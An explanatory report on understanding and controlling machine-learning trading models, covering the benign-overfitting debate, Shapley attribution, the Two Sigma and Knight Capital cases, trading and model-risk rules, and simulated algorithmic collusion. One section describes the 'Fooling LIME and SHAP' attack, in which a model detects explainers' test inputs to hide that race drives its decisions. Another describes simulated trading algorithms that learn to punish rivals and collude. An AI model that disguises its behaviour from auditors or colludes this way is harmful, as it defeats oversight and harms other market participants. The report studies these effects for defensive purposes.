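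Nagel reports that Kelly and Malamud also ran the model on artificial predictors that were as persistent as the real ones, and that it performed poorly. He objects to treating this as evidence that the real predictors contain useful information, because the artificial predictors had constant volatility, so the test also removed the volatility scaling. His own sign-flipping test avoids this problem, but he concedes that it cannot remove all the information, because changes in the predictors' volatility might themselves forecast returns.

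The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. According to *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), Kelly and Malamud now think that strategies based on predictor volatility summarise the model better than momentum does. The two sides still disagree about whether the model learned to use volatility or does so as a by-product of its formula. The test with reversed returns favours Nagel's view, at least for 12-month windows.

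Guo and colleagues propose an even simpler description. They added an intercept to the regression, which the original model lacked, and subtracted each feature's average from it. With 12,000 features and z = 1,000, the resulting strategy's returns had a correlation of 0.97 with those of a simple strategy that used the average return of the past 12 months as its forecast. The model earned no significant return beyond the simple strategy, and after 1975 neither strategy significantly outperformed the market. Over the full period, the market's Sharpe ratio was 0.51, higher than any of the models'.

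Guo and colleagues also matched the returns with predictors from randomly chosen periods. The version with correctly dated predictors ranked only at the 33rd percentile of these scrambled versions. This is strong evidence against the predictors' usefulness, though it comes from a modified model. They argue that the original model also worked because the average return affected its forecasts, through features whose own averages were not zero.

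Researchers still use the technique. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) applies ridge regression to as many as 20,000 random features to estimate a minimum for how predictable returns really are. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) follows the original procedure but stops at 50 features per month of data, on the grounds that the original study's gains disappear beyond that point. For a 12-month window, that would be 600 features.

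### Dividing one forecast among its inputs

Nagel's derivation works because the model's last step is a ridge regression. Few commercial models can be reduced to 12 weights in this way, and firms more often use feature attribution methods such as Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. Calculating Shapley values for a model requires only its inputs and outputs, whereas sparse autoencoders require access to its internal activity.

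A model with two inputs, momentum and volatility, might forecast a return of 0 basis points with neither, 2 with momentum alone, 4 with volatility alone and 10 with both. The method adds the inputs in every possible order, records how much each one changes the forecast, and averages each input's changes across the orders.

| Order | Change from momentum | Change from volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum first | 2 | 8 |
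| Volatility first | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 4 | 6 |

Momentum is credited with 4 basis points and volatility with 6, which add up to the forecast of 10. Fifteen inputs can be arranged in about 1.3 trillion orders. A computer can get the same answer from the 32,768 possible combinations of inputs, but for larger models the software usually estimates each input's credit from a sample.

The two credits leave out how the inputs work together. Momentum alone produces 2 basis points and volatility alone produces 4, so the other 4 of the 10 appear only when both are present, and the method splits those equally. The inputs would get the same credits in a model that simply added 4 for momentum and 6 for volatility. But if the momentum signal vanished, the forecast would fall to 6 in that model and to 4 in the original, and an operator who knew only the credits could not tell which to expect.

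### Correlated inputs

"Volatility alone" is also ambiguous. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so the analyst has to fill them in, usually with values from past data. When inputs are correlated, the credits depend on how the analyst chooses those values.

Suppose a model forecasts a return of 10 basis points when momentum is high and 0 when it is low, and ignores volatility. In the past data, both inputs were high half the time and both were low the other half, so the average forecast was 5. Today both are high and the forecast is 10, which leaves 5 basis points above the average to divide between the two inputs.

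The analyst can draw the missing input from the whole history, regardless of the known input's value. If only volatility is known to be high, momentum is still high in half the draws, and the average forecast stays at 5. Volatility gets no credit and momentum gets all 5 basis points. Alternatively, the analyst can draw only from months that match the known input. High volatility then always comes with high momentum, so knowing either input raises the average forecast to 10, and adding the second changes nothing. The two inputs split the credit equally, at 2.5 basis points each.

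Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The first identifies the inputs the model uses, so it is better for an operator who wants to know what would happen if a data feed failed. The second identifies the inputs that carry information about the forecast, which can include inputs the model never uses. However, the first runs the model on combinations that never occurred in the data, such as high momentum with low volatility, and a large network's output for these may be almost arbitrary.

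### Models built to deceive

SHAP is a widely used method for estimating Shapley values. LIME fits a simple model to a complex model's outputs for altered copies of a single record. Both methods rely on altered data that often look unrealistic, a weakness that Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019).

In one experiment, researchers built a classifier that decided by race when it received a real record from the COMPAS dataset of criminal defendants. A second component recognised the altered copies that LIME and SHAP relied on, and made the classifier decide those cases by an irrelevant input instead. As a result, LIME and SHAP often presented the irrelevant input as the most important one, although race determined the decisions about real people.

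*SHLIME* (2025) revisited the COMPAS experiment to look for ways to counter the attack. More realistic altered copies should help, because the hidden component would detect them less reliably. But realistic copies must preserve the correlations between inputs, which brings back the problem of crediting inputs that the model doesn't use.

A trading firm has little reason to deceive itself in this way. The attack matters more when a firm buys a model from a vendor that could profit from hiding how it works. The firm can protect itself by also testing the model on real records and checking whether the outputs vary with the suspect input.

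### What an operator could predict in a new market

The two methods would help an operator in different ways if, say, inflation suddenly rose far above anything in the past 12 months. Under Nagel's formula, the squared distance d² would be large for every past month. A d² of 2 reduces a similarity to 0.02, so all the similarities would be close to zero. The forecast would also be close to zero, and the strategy would hold almost nothing. The operator could work this out in advance. If inflation then settled at its new level, the most recent months would again resemble the present, and the strategy would start to trade on the few returns since the jump.

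The formula also shows where the strategy is vulnerable. Its positions tend to be largest when the predictors are calm, so a crash without warning would do the most damage. In the three-month example, three losses of 5% with the same weights would produce a forecast of −3.25%, so the strategy would bet against the market and lose money if prices rebounded. A hard limit on position size would reduce both losses. But the formula cannot show whether momentum will remain profitable, and the results since 1975 are not encouraging.

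Shapley values would be more useful after the jump in inflation than before it. If inflation had rarely received much credit and suddenly accounted for most of the forecast, the operator would have a reason to investigate. Values calculated before the jump would not show how the model would respond to it, because they divide up one forecast made under the old conditions.

An operator could test in advance how the model would trade under very high inflation by feeding it invented months and looking at its forecasts. Kelly and colleagues did something similar when they varied one predictor at a time between its lowest and highest historical values. The model forecast gains when stock-market variance or corporate credit spreads were at their lowest, and almost no gains once either reached a moderate level. An operator could extend the test beyond the historical range to see how the model would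 trade, but would have no past returns from such a market to check whether those trades would make money.

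## Two Sigma's undetected changes to live trading models

Testing a model on invented months of market data shows how it would trade with its parameters at the time of the test. If someone changes the parameters later, the results no longer apply, and the operator may not know. This is roughly what happened at Two Sigma, a New York hedge fund firm that managed about $60 billion in 2023. For 21 months, one of its researchers made unauthorised changes to models that were trading clients' money.

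The fullest account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order of 16 January 2025 against a pair of Two Sigma companies (SEC, 2025). The companies settled the charges without admitting or denying the findings, so no court has tested them. The order is probably right about the main events, because Two Sigma says it reported the problem itself, and it repaid the funds that had lost money.

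### Code in one place, parameters in another

*Hedge Fund Two Sigma Is Hit by Trading Scandal* (Zuckerman and Chung, Wall Street Journal, 2023) describes the firm's models as thousands of lines of Java code that take in data and make the predictions behind its trades. According to the SEC's order, Two Sigma kept model code in a protected file. Some machine-learning models had too many parameters to fit there, so the firm stored those parameters in a separate database. Many employees had unrestricted access to that database, according to the summary of the SEC's findings in ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025).

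The sizes of Two Sigma's models are not public, but an example shows how the problem arises. Five thousand lines of code at 40 characters each take up about 200 kilobytes. A network with 100 million parameters at four bytes each takes up 400 megabytes, or 2,000 times as much.

Two Sigma had an approval process for new models and for small changes to existing ones, but it did not cover edits to the database. Someone could change how a model traded by editing the database, without touching the protected file or needing approval.

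Guarding the code makes sense when programmers write the trading rules by hand, because the code then determines nearly all of the model's behaviour. It protects much less of a learned model. In the two-coefficient stock forecast from the first section, changing the coefficient on yesterday's return from −0.10 to +0.10 moves the forecast for the fallen stock from +0.40% to −0.20%. The firm then bets £200,000 that the stock will fall further, instead of buying £400,000 of it. The formula is the same, and a reviewer comparing the old and new code would find no difference.

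It is disputed whether the researcher altered the models themselves. A person close to the situation told Zuckerman and Chung that the researcher had only adjusted how they were calibrated. Such an adjustment can be routine, but in a learned system it can also reverse every trade. Aaron Brown, a veteran quantitative analyst with no knowledge of the case, told the Journal that well-run firms require disclosure and approval for both kinds of change.

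### Four years between the warning and the repair

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2019 or earlier | Employees recognise that weaknesses in the way the firm handles certain models could hurt clients' returns |
| November 2021 | A researcher starts making unauthorised changes to live models |
| May 2022 | An accidental overwrite shows that the danger is real |
| June 2022 | The firm introduces a ticket system for changes, but it applies them without review |
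| August 2023 | The unauthorised changes, by now to 14 models, come to an end, and the firm begins to address the weaknesses |
| October 2023 | The firm adopts new policies |

Two Sigma had about 32 months between the first recorded warning and the first unauthorised change. If it had restricted access to the database in that time, the researcher would have needed someone else's help or approval to make it.

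The accidental overwrite in May 2022 showed that the firm needed better controls even if it trusted all its staff. By then the researcher had been altering models for about six months, though nothing in the SEC's announcement suggests that the firm knew. The ticket system was only a partial response. A typical ticket system records staff requests, which helps investigators later, but change control also requires somebody to judge whether a change should happen. The unauthorised changes continued for another 14 months.

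It is unclear why the firm waited so long. Its founders, John Overdeck and David Siegel, were in a dispute, and a March 2023 regulatory filing warned that it was affecting employees' ability to carry out key research, engineering and business projects. Overdeck ran the researchers who designed the models, and Siegel's engineers built the systems that carried out the trades, according to Hindustan Times' *A Hedge-Fund Billionaire’s Two Bitter Wars*. A database of model parameters would not clearly belong to either group. This may explain some of the delay, but the SEC did not make that connection when it announced the settlement.

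### Placing the same bet twice

A firm with many forecasting models gains little from a new one that repeats what the others predict. Quantitative firms therefore often decorrelate a new model, which means subtracting the part of its forecast that existing models already provide. The changes at Two Sigma seem to have undone this. In *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), which announced a later lawsuit against the researcher, the SEC alleges that the changes caused his models to effectively replicate the forecasts of other Two Sigma models.

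A simplified example shows why it would matter. It is an illustration, not the firm's formula. A new model's forecast overlaps with an existing one:

new forecast = 0.8 × existing forecast + new part

Before trading, the firm applies a correction, c:

corrected forecast = new forecast − c × existing forecast

If c is 0.8, only the new part remains. If someone sets c to zero, the whole new forecast goes through, including the part the firm already trades on. Suppose the existing model predicts that a stock will rise 1.0%, and the new part is 0.1%. The uncorrected new forecast is then 0.9%. The firm adds the two models' forecasts together and buys $100,000 of stock for each 0.1% of predicted rise.

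| | c = 0.8 | c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing model's forecast | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| New model's contribution | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Total forecast | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| Amount bought | $1.1 million | $1.9 million |
| Gain or loss if the price moves 1% | $11,000 | $19,000 |

The extra $800,000 increases the old bet without adding any new information about the stock, so the fund depends more heavily on one idea. Suppose that across many stocks the existing forecast has a standard deviation of 1% and the new part varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.6%. The existing forecast then accounts for 1 / (1 + 0.36) = 74% of the total variance with the correction, and 3.24 / (3.24 + 0.36) = 90% without it.

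The change also overstates the new model's contribution. If the stock rises 1%, the corrected model earns $1,000 on its own $100,000 position, and the uncorrected one earns $9,000 on $900,000. The firm could have earned the other $8,000 by buying more stock based on the old model. A researcher whose bonus depended on his model's profits would appear to have done nine times as well.

### Gains for some funds, losses for others

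According to the SEC's order, some Two Sigma funds gained more than $400 million from the changes, and others lost about $165 million, which the firm repaid. Two Sigma's first estimates in October 2023, as reported by Zuckerman and Chung, were $450 million in gains, partly in funds where the firm's executives and employees invest alongside clients, and $170 million in losses, mostly for clients.

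These losses are measured against what the funds would otherwise have earned, so a fund could have lost money by this measure and still had a profitable year. To calculate them, a firm has to estimate which trades the models would have made with their approved parameters and what those trades would have earned. The estimates can't be exact, partly because large trades move prices.

In the example above, doubling the bet gains or loses an extra $8,000, depending on whether the old forecast is right. The same kind of change could easily have helped some funds and hurt others if they traded different securities or gave the altered models different weights. This is an inference, since the published figures don't show which funds used which models.

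The finance columnist Matt Levine joked in Money Stuff's *Two Sigma Had a Rogue Calibrator* (2023) that making clients a net $280 million is broadly good work. More seriously, he argued that the changes had presumably raised returns for a while, while also increasing risk. For a firm that wants its models to make independent bets, unexpectedly high returns can be an early sign of trouble.

The two companies agreed to civil penalties of $45 million each, $90 million in total. In a part of the case unrelated to the models, the SEC found that Two Sigma had broken a whistleblower protection rule by requiring departing staff to state that they had filed no complaint with any government agency. In a statement to InvestmentNews, reported in *NYC advisors ignored vulnerabilities in models for four years, fined $90M* (2025), Two Sigma said it was pleased to have settled the matter, had promptly compensated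 the affected clients and had improved its policies, procedures and oversight.

### The case against Jian Wu

The SEC did not name the researcher when it announced the settlement. On 11 September 2025, the SEC sued Jian Wu, a former senior vice president at Two Sigma, and federal prosecutors in Manhattan announced an indictment against him the same day. Wu was not a party to the firm's settlement, so the settlement's findings do not establish his guilt.

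The SEC alleges that Wu secretly manipulated at least 14 models he created or helped create, told Two Sigma that their forecasts were unique, and received millions of dollars in incentive pay as a result. It says the changes cost certain clients at least $165 million. It wants the court to make him give up the gains with interest, fine him, and bar him from working for an investment adviser.

*Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes covert changes to parameters after the firm had approved and released the models. The indictment also alleges that when the firm uncovered the scheme, Wu altered the parameters again to hide what he had done. If so, he could still change live models after his employer had begun to suspect him. He faces one count each of wire fraud, securities fraud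 and money laundering, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison.

Prosecutors say Wu's inflated pay for 2022 was about $23 million. ThinkAdvisor reports that Wu said he had earned $2.8 million the year before. Whether or not the allegations are true, an eightfold rise gave the firm a good reason to examine how his models had made money.

Wu denied responsibility in December 2023, when he asked a court to make Two Sigma identify the employees who had spoken about him to investors and journalists. He blamed any losses on the firm's "abysmally weak controls" and reckless investment decisions, and said researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. The SEC's findings support his claim that controls were weak, but don't show whether such changes were common. If they were, other models may also have been trading with parameters that nobody had reviewed. Weak controls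 would not rebut the allegation that he misled the firm about what his models were doing.

West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025) reports that the petition ended in 2024 and that the government wants to seize Wu's Manhattan apartment. Wu was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges, and no verdict or settlement in either case appears to have been reported since.

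### Whether opacity was to blame

The direct cause was a lack of change control. Many people could alter live parameters, and nobody had to check their changes. A model that everyone understood would have been just as vulnerable in the same database. In the simplified example, anyone who looked would have seen 0 instead of 0.8, though the real parameters may have been harder to interpret.

Machine learning did contribute, because the size of the models was the reason their parameters were outside the protected file. It may also have made unusual trades seem less suspicious. People who are used to a system that buys stocks for reasons they can't explain will probably be slower to ask why it is buying more of them. There is no direct evidence that this happened at Two Sigma, but the altered models traded for 21 months before senior managers noticed.

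Trading results alone were unlikely to reveal the problem. The gains and losses in the SEC's order add up to roughly $565 million, about 1% of the $60 billion the firm managed. If the firm's returns had a standard deviation of 10% a year, chance would typically move them by about 13% over 21 months. The effect on particular funds may have been much larger, but it was often a profit, which people are less inclined to investigate. Facebook's engineers similarly took months to diagnose a ranking fault whose effects they could already see. Exposure caps like Man AHL's could have limited the doubled bets at Two Sigma, but would not have revealed their cause.

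US bank regulators recommend checking forecasts for accuracy, but that might also have missed the change, because a model that copies a good forecast also forecasts well. Two Sigma's executives finally became alert to the problem in the summer of 2023 because some of the models were more correlated with each other than expected, according to Zuckerman and Chung.

A firm can check for this without understanding how any model works. In the simplified example, the new model's contribution has a correlation of zero with the existing forecast when the correction is in place, and 0.8 when it is not. If both models forecast 1,000 stocks, chance typically produces a correlation of about 1/√1000, or 0.03, on any one day. Stocks in the same industry tend to have similar forecasts, so the 1,000 may be equivalent to only 100 independent ones, which would raise the typical chance correlation to 0.1. Because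 0.8 is far above that, the firm could have seen the change on the first day. Real changes may be smaller and harder to spot, and it is unclear how closely Two Sigma was watching these correlations before 2023.

Detecting that a parameter has changed is easier still. When a firm approves a model, it can compute a checksum, a short code derived from all the model's parameters, and recompute it every day. If even one of 100 million parameters has changed, the code will almost certainly be different. This works even if nobody can interpret the model.

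Many firms routinely refit their models to new data, which legitimately changes the checksum, so someone has to decide whether the new parameters are safe. A reviewer can read two coefficients, but with 100 million, the reviewer has to run the old and new versions on the same past data and compare their forecasts, trades and correlations with other models. Opacity therefore makes the firm depend on the second level of understanding, behaviour in aggregate.

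The comparison also needs data that the model's author did not choose. Prosecutors allege that Wu tested his models on data sets that misrepresented how they would perform after release. If so, a reviewer who relied on those tests would have approved a model that performed differently in live trading.

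## Trading rules based on limits and a stop button

The changes at Two Sigma went on for 21 months, while a software fault at Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 lasted about 45 minutes. Knight, a US broker that accounted for roughly a tenth of all trading in listed US shares at the time, lost more than $460 million. US and European rules require trading firms to have automatic limits that could stop a fault like Knight's early, and they work whether or not anyone understands the software behind the orders.

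### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. Knight used a router called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. A counter stopped Power Peg once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if anyone switched it on.

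In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would handle small investors' orders from 1 August. The new code reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When orders for the programme reached that server, they started Power Peg.

The 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 trades per order. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short another $3.15 billion, which it would have to buy back. Its trades also moved prices for everyone else. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight made up more than half the trading volume.

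Knight had several chances to prevent or reduce the loss. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not set these up as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The account where the unwanted positions accumulated had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. The positions eventually totalled $6.65 billion and, if they grew at a steady rate, passed the limit in less than a second.

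Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen soon after the market opened. The screen did not show the limits or raise any alarm, and heavy trading delayed its figures. Technicians then tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which started Power Peg on those servers too. Knight could have disconnected the router without knowing what was wrong with it, but its staff had no guidance on when to do that.

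Programmers wrote every line of Power Peg, and it had no fitted parameters, so the case is not evidence about machine learning. Anyone who read the code and knew which server it was on could have predicted what would happen. The case shows why even readable software needs limits, since it can do something its operator did not expect much faster than people can diagnose the problem.

### What the rules require

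The SEC had already adopted the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) to prevent this kind of accident, in *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010). The rule applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. They must have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, for each customer and for the firm as a whole. The controls must also block orders that exceed limits on price or size, or that look like duplicates. The firm must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

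Knight did carry out a review and concluded that it complied with the rule. But its staff mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate saying the firm had "processes" to comply with it, and did not notice that the wording was wrong. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to quote live prices. It fixed that problem but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule.

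The EU's equivalent, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), is much more specific. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. A firm must test a new trading algorithm separately from the live system before using it, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise its use. The firm must record every material change to its trading software, including who made it and who approved it. A designated person must also review material changes to the live environment. The regulation's definition of that environment includes "dependent databases", so a rule worded this way would cover a parameter database like Two Sigma's.

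Once the algorithm is trading, both the trader in charge and an independent risk team must monitor it in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. The kill function, or stop button, must be able to immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders, so the firm has to know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order.

Every year, the firm's risk managers write a report on the algorithms and controls, which internal auditors check and senior management approves. The firm also has to test its systems at twice the highest message and trade volumes of the previous six months. This should reveal a monitoring screen that falls behind in heavy trading, as Knight's did. But the firm is assessing itself, and Knight's review shows that self-assessment can be of little use if staff only confirm that the existing controls work.

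### One oversized order

In an example from the first section, a stock-picking model received the previous day's closing price as £1 instead of £100, forecast a large rise and ordered £10 million of the stock. Suppose the firm now has controls like those in the EU regulation. The limits used here are invented because the regulation lets firms choose their own.

| Check before the order leaves | Firm's setting | One order of £10 million | Repeated orders of £900,000 |
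|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Within 5% of the current price | Passes | Pass |
| Order value | At most £1 million | Blocked | Pass |
| Total position, including unfilled orders | At most £5 million | Blocked | Sixth order blocked |
| Repeated executions | Shut down after 10 | Not reached | Not reached |

The single order passes the price check, because the error was in yesterday's price and the firm is offering to buy at today's, but the limit on order value stops it. If the firm wants to make the trade, its risk managers must verify it and a named person must authorise it as an exception.

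An algorithm that splits its purchases into smaller orders is harder to control. Each £900,000 order is under the order-size limit, but the sixth would raise the total to £5.4 million, so the position limit blocks it. This works only because the firm counts orders as soon as it sends them, as the EU regulation requires. Knight's position limits left out orders still waiting for execution.

The trader sees the alert and uses the kill function. If three of the five orders have already gone through, the firm still owns £2.7 million of a stock it bought by mistake, and loses £135,000 if it sells at 5% less. A stop button cannot undo trades, and it can create a new risk if it halts the algorithm after it has bought one asset but before it has sold another to offset it. The regulation therefore also requires plans for managing the positions that remain after a shutdown.

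Choosing the settings also requires some knowledge of how the algorithm normally behaves. A £1 million cap on order size suits a strategy that usually places orders of £400,000. If the strategy sometimes needed to place orders of £3 million, the firm would have to raise the cap, which would let larger mistaken orders through.

### Asking whether the model makes sense

Banks also have guidance on model risk, which deals with the model itself. Before the firm used the model in this example, a reviewer might have asked whether a relationship fitted to price falls of a few per cent should apply to a fall of 99%. That question could have exposed the problem.

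The main US guidance was a 2011 document known as SR 11-7 until 17 April 2026, when the three federal bank regulators replaced it. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the change. The new text, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2, is the non-binding guidance for larger banks mentioned in the first section.

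Conceptual soundness is one of the main ideas in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Evaluating it involves assessing a model's design, assumptions, choice of data and testing. The regulators accept that for some models, measuring interpretability or comparing the model with others may be more practical than evaluating its theory. The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", which means criticism by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them and the influence to get them fixed.

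The trading rules and the guidance cover different systems. The guidance does not count software as a model if it follows fixed rules and has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, so the guidance probably would not have applied to Knight's router. The market access rule applied to the router's orders regardless of how the software produced them. A bank with excellent order limits can still trade on a forecast that makes no sense.

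The 2026 guidance covers machine-learning models but not generative AI or AI agents, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing. Banks are supposed to rely on their general risk management for these. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, agrees that the old guidance was a poor fit for large language models but criticises the regulators for removing it without a replacement. The OCC said that the regulators planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and AI agents.

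The regulators also say they will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow the guidance, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices. The guidance is therefore much weaker than the trading rules, under which the SEC could penalise Knight for missing controls.

### When nobody can explain the model

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues favour allowing some less explainable models and suggest how regulators could decide when to do so. First, the firm would have to justify using such a model over a simpler one by showing how much better it performs across a range of very different inputs. Regulators could then grant a limited waiver if the model falls only somewhat short of the standard and its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better".

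The waiver would come with conditions. The firm might have to test repeatedly whether the model gives stable results, sometimes with outside testers, and monitor its outputs. It might also need a circuit breaker, which automatically halts the model in extreme or unexpected conditions. For models that could seriously harm the firm or its customers, the firm would have to be ready to stop using them as soon as it finds a flaw. The paper's proposed controls for models that can't be explained are therefore much the same as those in the trading rules.

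Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write mainly about banks and insurers, and uses such as credit decisions and capital requirements. In trading, the performance test would be hard for a strategy like Man Group's to meet, because it may take many years of returns to separate skill from luck. An execution algorithm like JP Morgan's would meet it more easily.

Some supervisors are stricter. The paper reports that the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates does not consider a model bought from an outside supplier fit for purpose unless the firm fully understands it. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggests that insurers could limit complex AI to challenging or refining more traditional models. A trading firm could similarly let a neural network block or reduce a simple model's trades but not start its own.

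Automatic updating is another difficulty. The Bank of England pointed out in 2025 that complex models may update themselves as new data arrive, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues add that it is unclear what then counts as a change to the model. This also affects the EU's trading rules, which require a person to review every material change. A firm that refits its model every night could automatically compare the old and new versions and call in a reviewer whenever their trades differ by more than, say, 10%. But a series of 5% changes would pass without review unless the firm also compared each new version with the last one a person approved.

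### Traders that learn to hold back

Order limits and model reviews both apply to one firm at a time, but problems can arise from several firms' algorithms acting at once. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated such a case in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. The algorithms learned to trade in a way that earned them more than competing would have, without any agreement, communication or intent.

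Hao Yang (2025), who reviewed the paper for a workshop, describes the market as a repeated and generalised version of the economist Albert Kyle's 1985 model. In Kyle's model, informed speculators know something about an asset's true value, while noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. Market makers set the price based on the total of everyone's orders, so a speculator who buys heavily pushes the price up and earns less on each share.

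The simulated speculators use Q-learning, a method in which software learns from the results of its own actions. Each algorithm keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from every possible order in every situation. After each trade it updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (latest profit + γ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α sets how quickly the estimate changes, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future profits count. The algorithm usually places the order with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random.

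A one-round example shows why holding back can be profitable. Two speculators know that a share is worth £1.20 more than its price. Every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by 1p, and both pay the higher price.

| | Shares bought by A and B | Price rise | Profit for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 40,000 and 40,000 | 80p | £16,000 and £16,000 |
| Both hold back | 30,000 and 30,000 | 60p | £18,000 and £18,000 |
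| Only A holds back | 30,000 and 45,000 | 75p | £13,500 and £20,250 |

The first row shows competition, in which neither speculator could earn more by changing only its own order. Both earn more if both hold back, but the price then reflects only half of what they know instead of two-thirds. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of research on how markets work, similarly describes the simulated algorithms as reacting too little to information, which makes prices less informative and harms liquidity, the ease with which others can trade.

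If A holds back, B can earn an extra £2,250 by buying 45,000 shares, so B has a reason not to hold back. Dou and colleagues found two ways in which the algorithms ended up holding back anyway.

The first is a price-trigger strategy. The speculators cannot see each other's orders, but they can see the price. Both hold back until the price moves further than their cautious orders would move it, and then they trade aggressively for a while. If A responds to B's larger order by trading aggressively for the next two rounds, B loses £4,000 over those rounds compared with holding back, which is more than the £2,250 it gained.

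This strategy depends on recognising a large order from the price. In the example, B's larger order adds 15p to the price, which A can detect if noise trading typically moves the price by 5p, but not if it typically moves it by 50p. Accordingly, Dou and colleagues found this strategy when noise trading risk was low and a large share of investors did not respond to information.

In other conditions, the algorithms held back because of a fault in how they learn, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning bias. Suppose A is holding back at 30,000 shares. B would earn £20,000 on average by buying 40,000 shares and £18,000 by buying 30,000. After a run of bad luck, B's estimate for the larger order falls to £15,000. B then chooses the smaller order almost every time, so it rarely gets the results that would correct the estimate. The opposite error tends to correct itself. If good luck makes an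 order look better than it is, B keeps placing that order, and the new results bring the estimate down.

This bias affects larger orders more, because a random price movement applies to more shares and causes larger swings in profit. If A and B learn in the same way, both can end up placing orders that are too small, even though neither is responding to the other. The survey calls this "artificial stupidity" and says it persists even in efficient markets.

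Researchers can test for punishment by forcing one algorithm to break the pattern, even if they don't understand everything in the tables. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* describes such tests on product-pricing software, in which researchers make one algorithm cut its price and see whether its rivals retaliate. In the trading example, they could make B buy 45,000 shares once. If A then trades more aggressively for a few rounds, it has learned to punish. If A carries on as before, a shared learning bias is more likely.

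### How far the simulations apply to real markets

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion. He argues that collusion requires a secret agreement, and the researchers say there was none. His objection to the word is fair, and the difference may matter in court. But the other investors in the example get the same less informative price whether the speculators agreed to hold back or learned to do it separately.

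A more serious doubt is whether real trading systems would behave like the simulated ones. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review of the research, notes that empirical evidence is lacking and that learning software has difficulty with complex, changing markets. It also warns that the results might depend heavily on details of the learning algorithm. The simulated systems' tables of estimated profits are much simpler than large neural networks, and real trading firms have staff who watch the results and change the software.

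Later research makes it harder to dismiss the effect as a quirk of Q-learning. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* reports that several kinds of neural network have also learned to keep prices above the competitive level. In a 2026 study by Frick, a more modern method did so after much less training than standard Q-learning needs. However, these results concern product pricing, where each firm sets its own price, while a trading firm has to infer its rivals' behaviour from a noisy market price.

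The simulated market is also simple. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) points out that the market makers in an earlier version of the Dou study followed a fixed rule. In modern markets, many firms both supply liquidity and trade on information, so they might learn to exploit speculators who hold back.

New competitors could have a similar effect. If a third speculator in the example also bought 30,000 shares, the price would rise by 90p and each would earn £9,000. The competitive amount for three speculators is 30,000 shares each, so the original two would gain nothing from their restraint. But if the newcomer's algorithm had the same bias, all three might settle on 20,000 shares and earn £12,000 each. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* notes more generally that a market can work well when traders make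 independent mistakes, but algorithms with similar training data or the same underlying model may make the same mistakes.

Engineers seeking profit are more likely to correct the learning bias than to stop punishment. An engineer at B's firm who noticed that its orders were too small could increase them and earn more. If A's algorithm had learned to punish large orders, the same change would soon lose money, and the engineer might reverse it. But punishment requires conditions that many markets may not meet. The simulations are good evidence that learning algorithms can suppress competition, but weak evidence of how often this happens in real markets.

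### Why order limits would miss it

Suppose the share in the last example costs £20 and both speculators' firms use the limits from the table of checks. When the speculators compete, each places an order for about £800,000 and the price rises by 4%. When they hold back, each places an order for about £600,000 and the price rises by 3%. Both cases are within the £1 million cap and the 5% price limit. Holding back takes the firms further from their limits, because the limits are meant to stop firms trading too much and these algorithms are trading too little.

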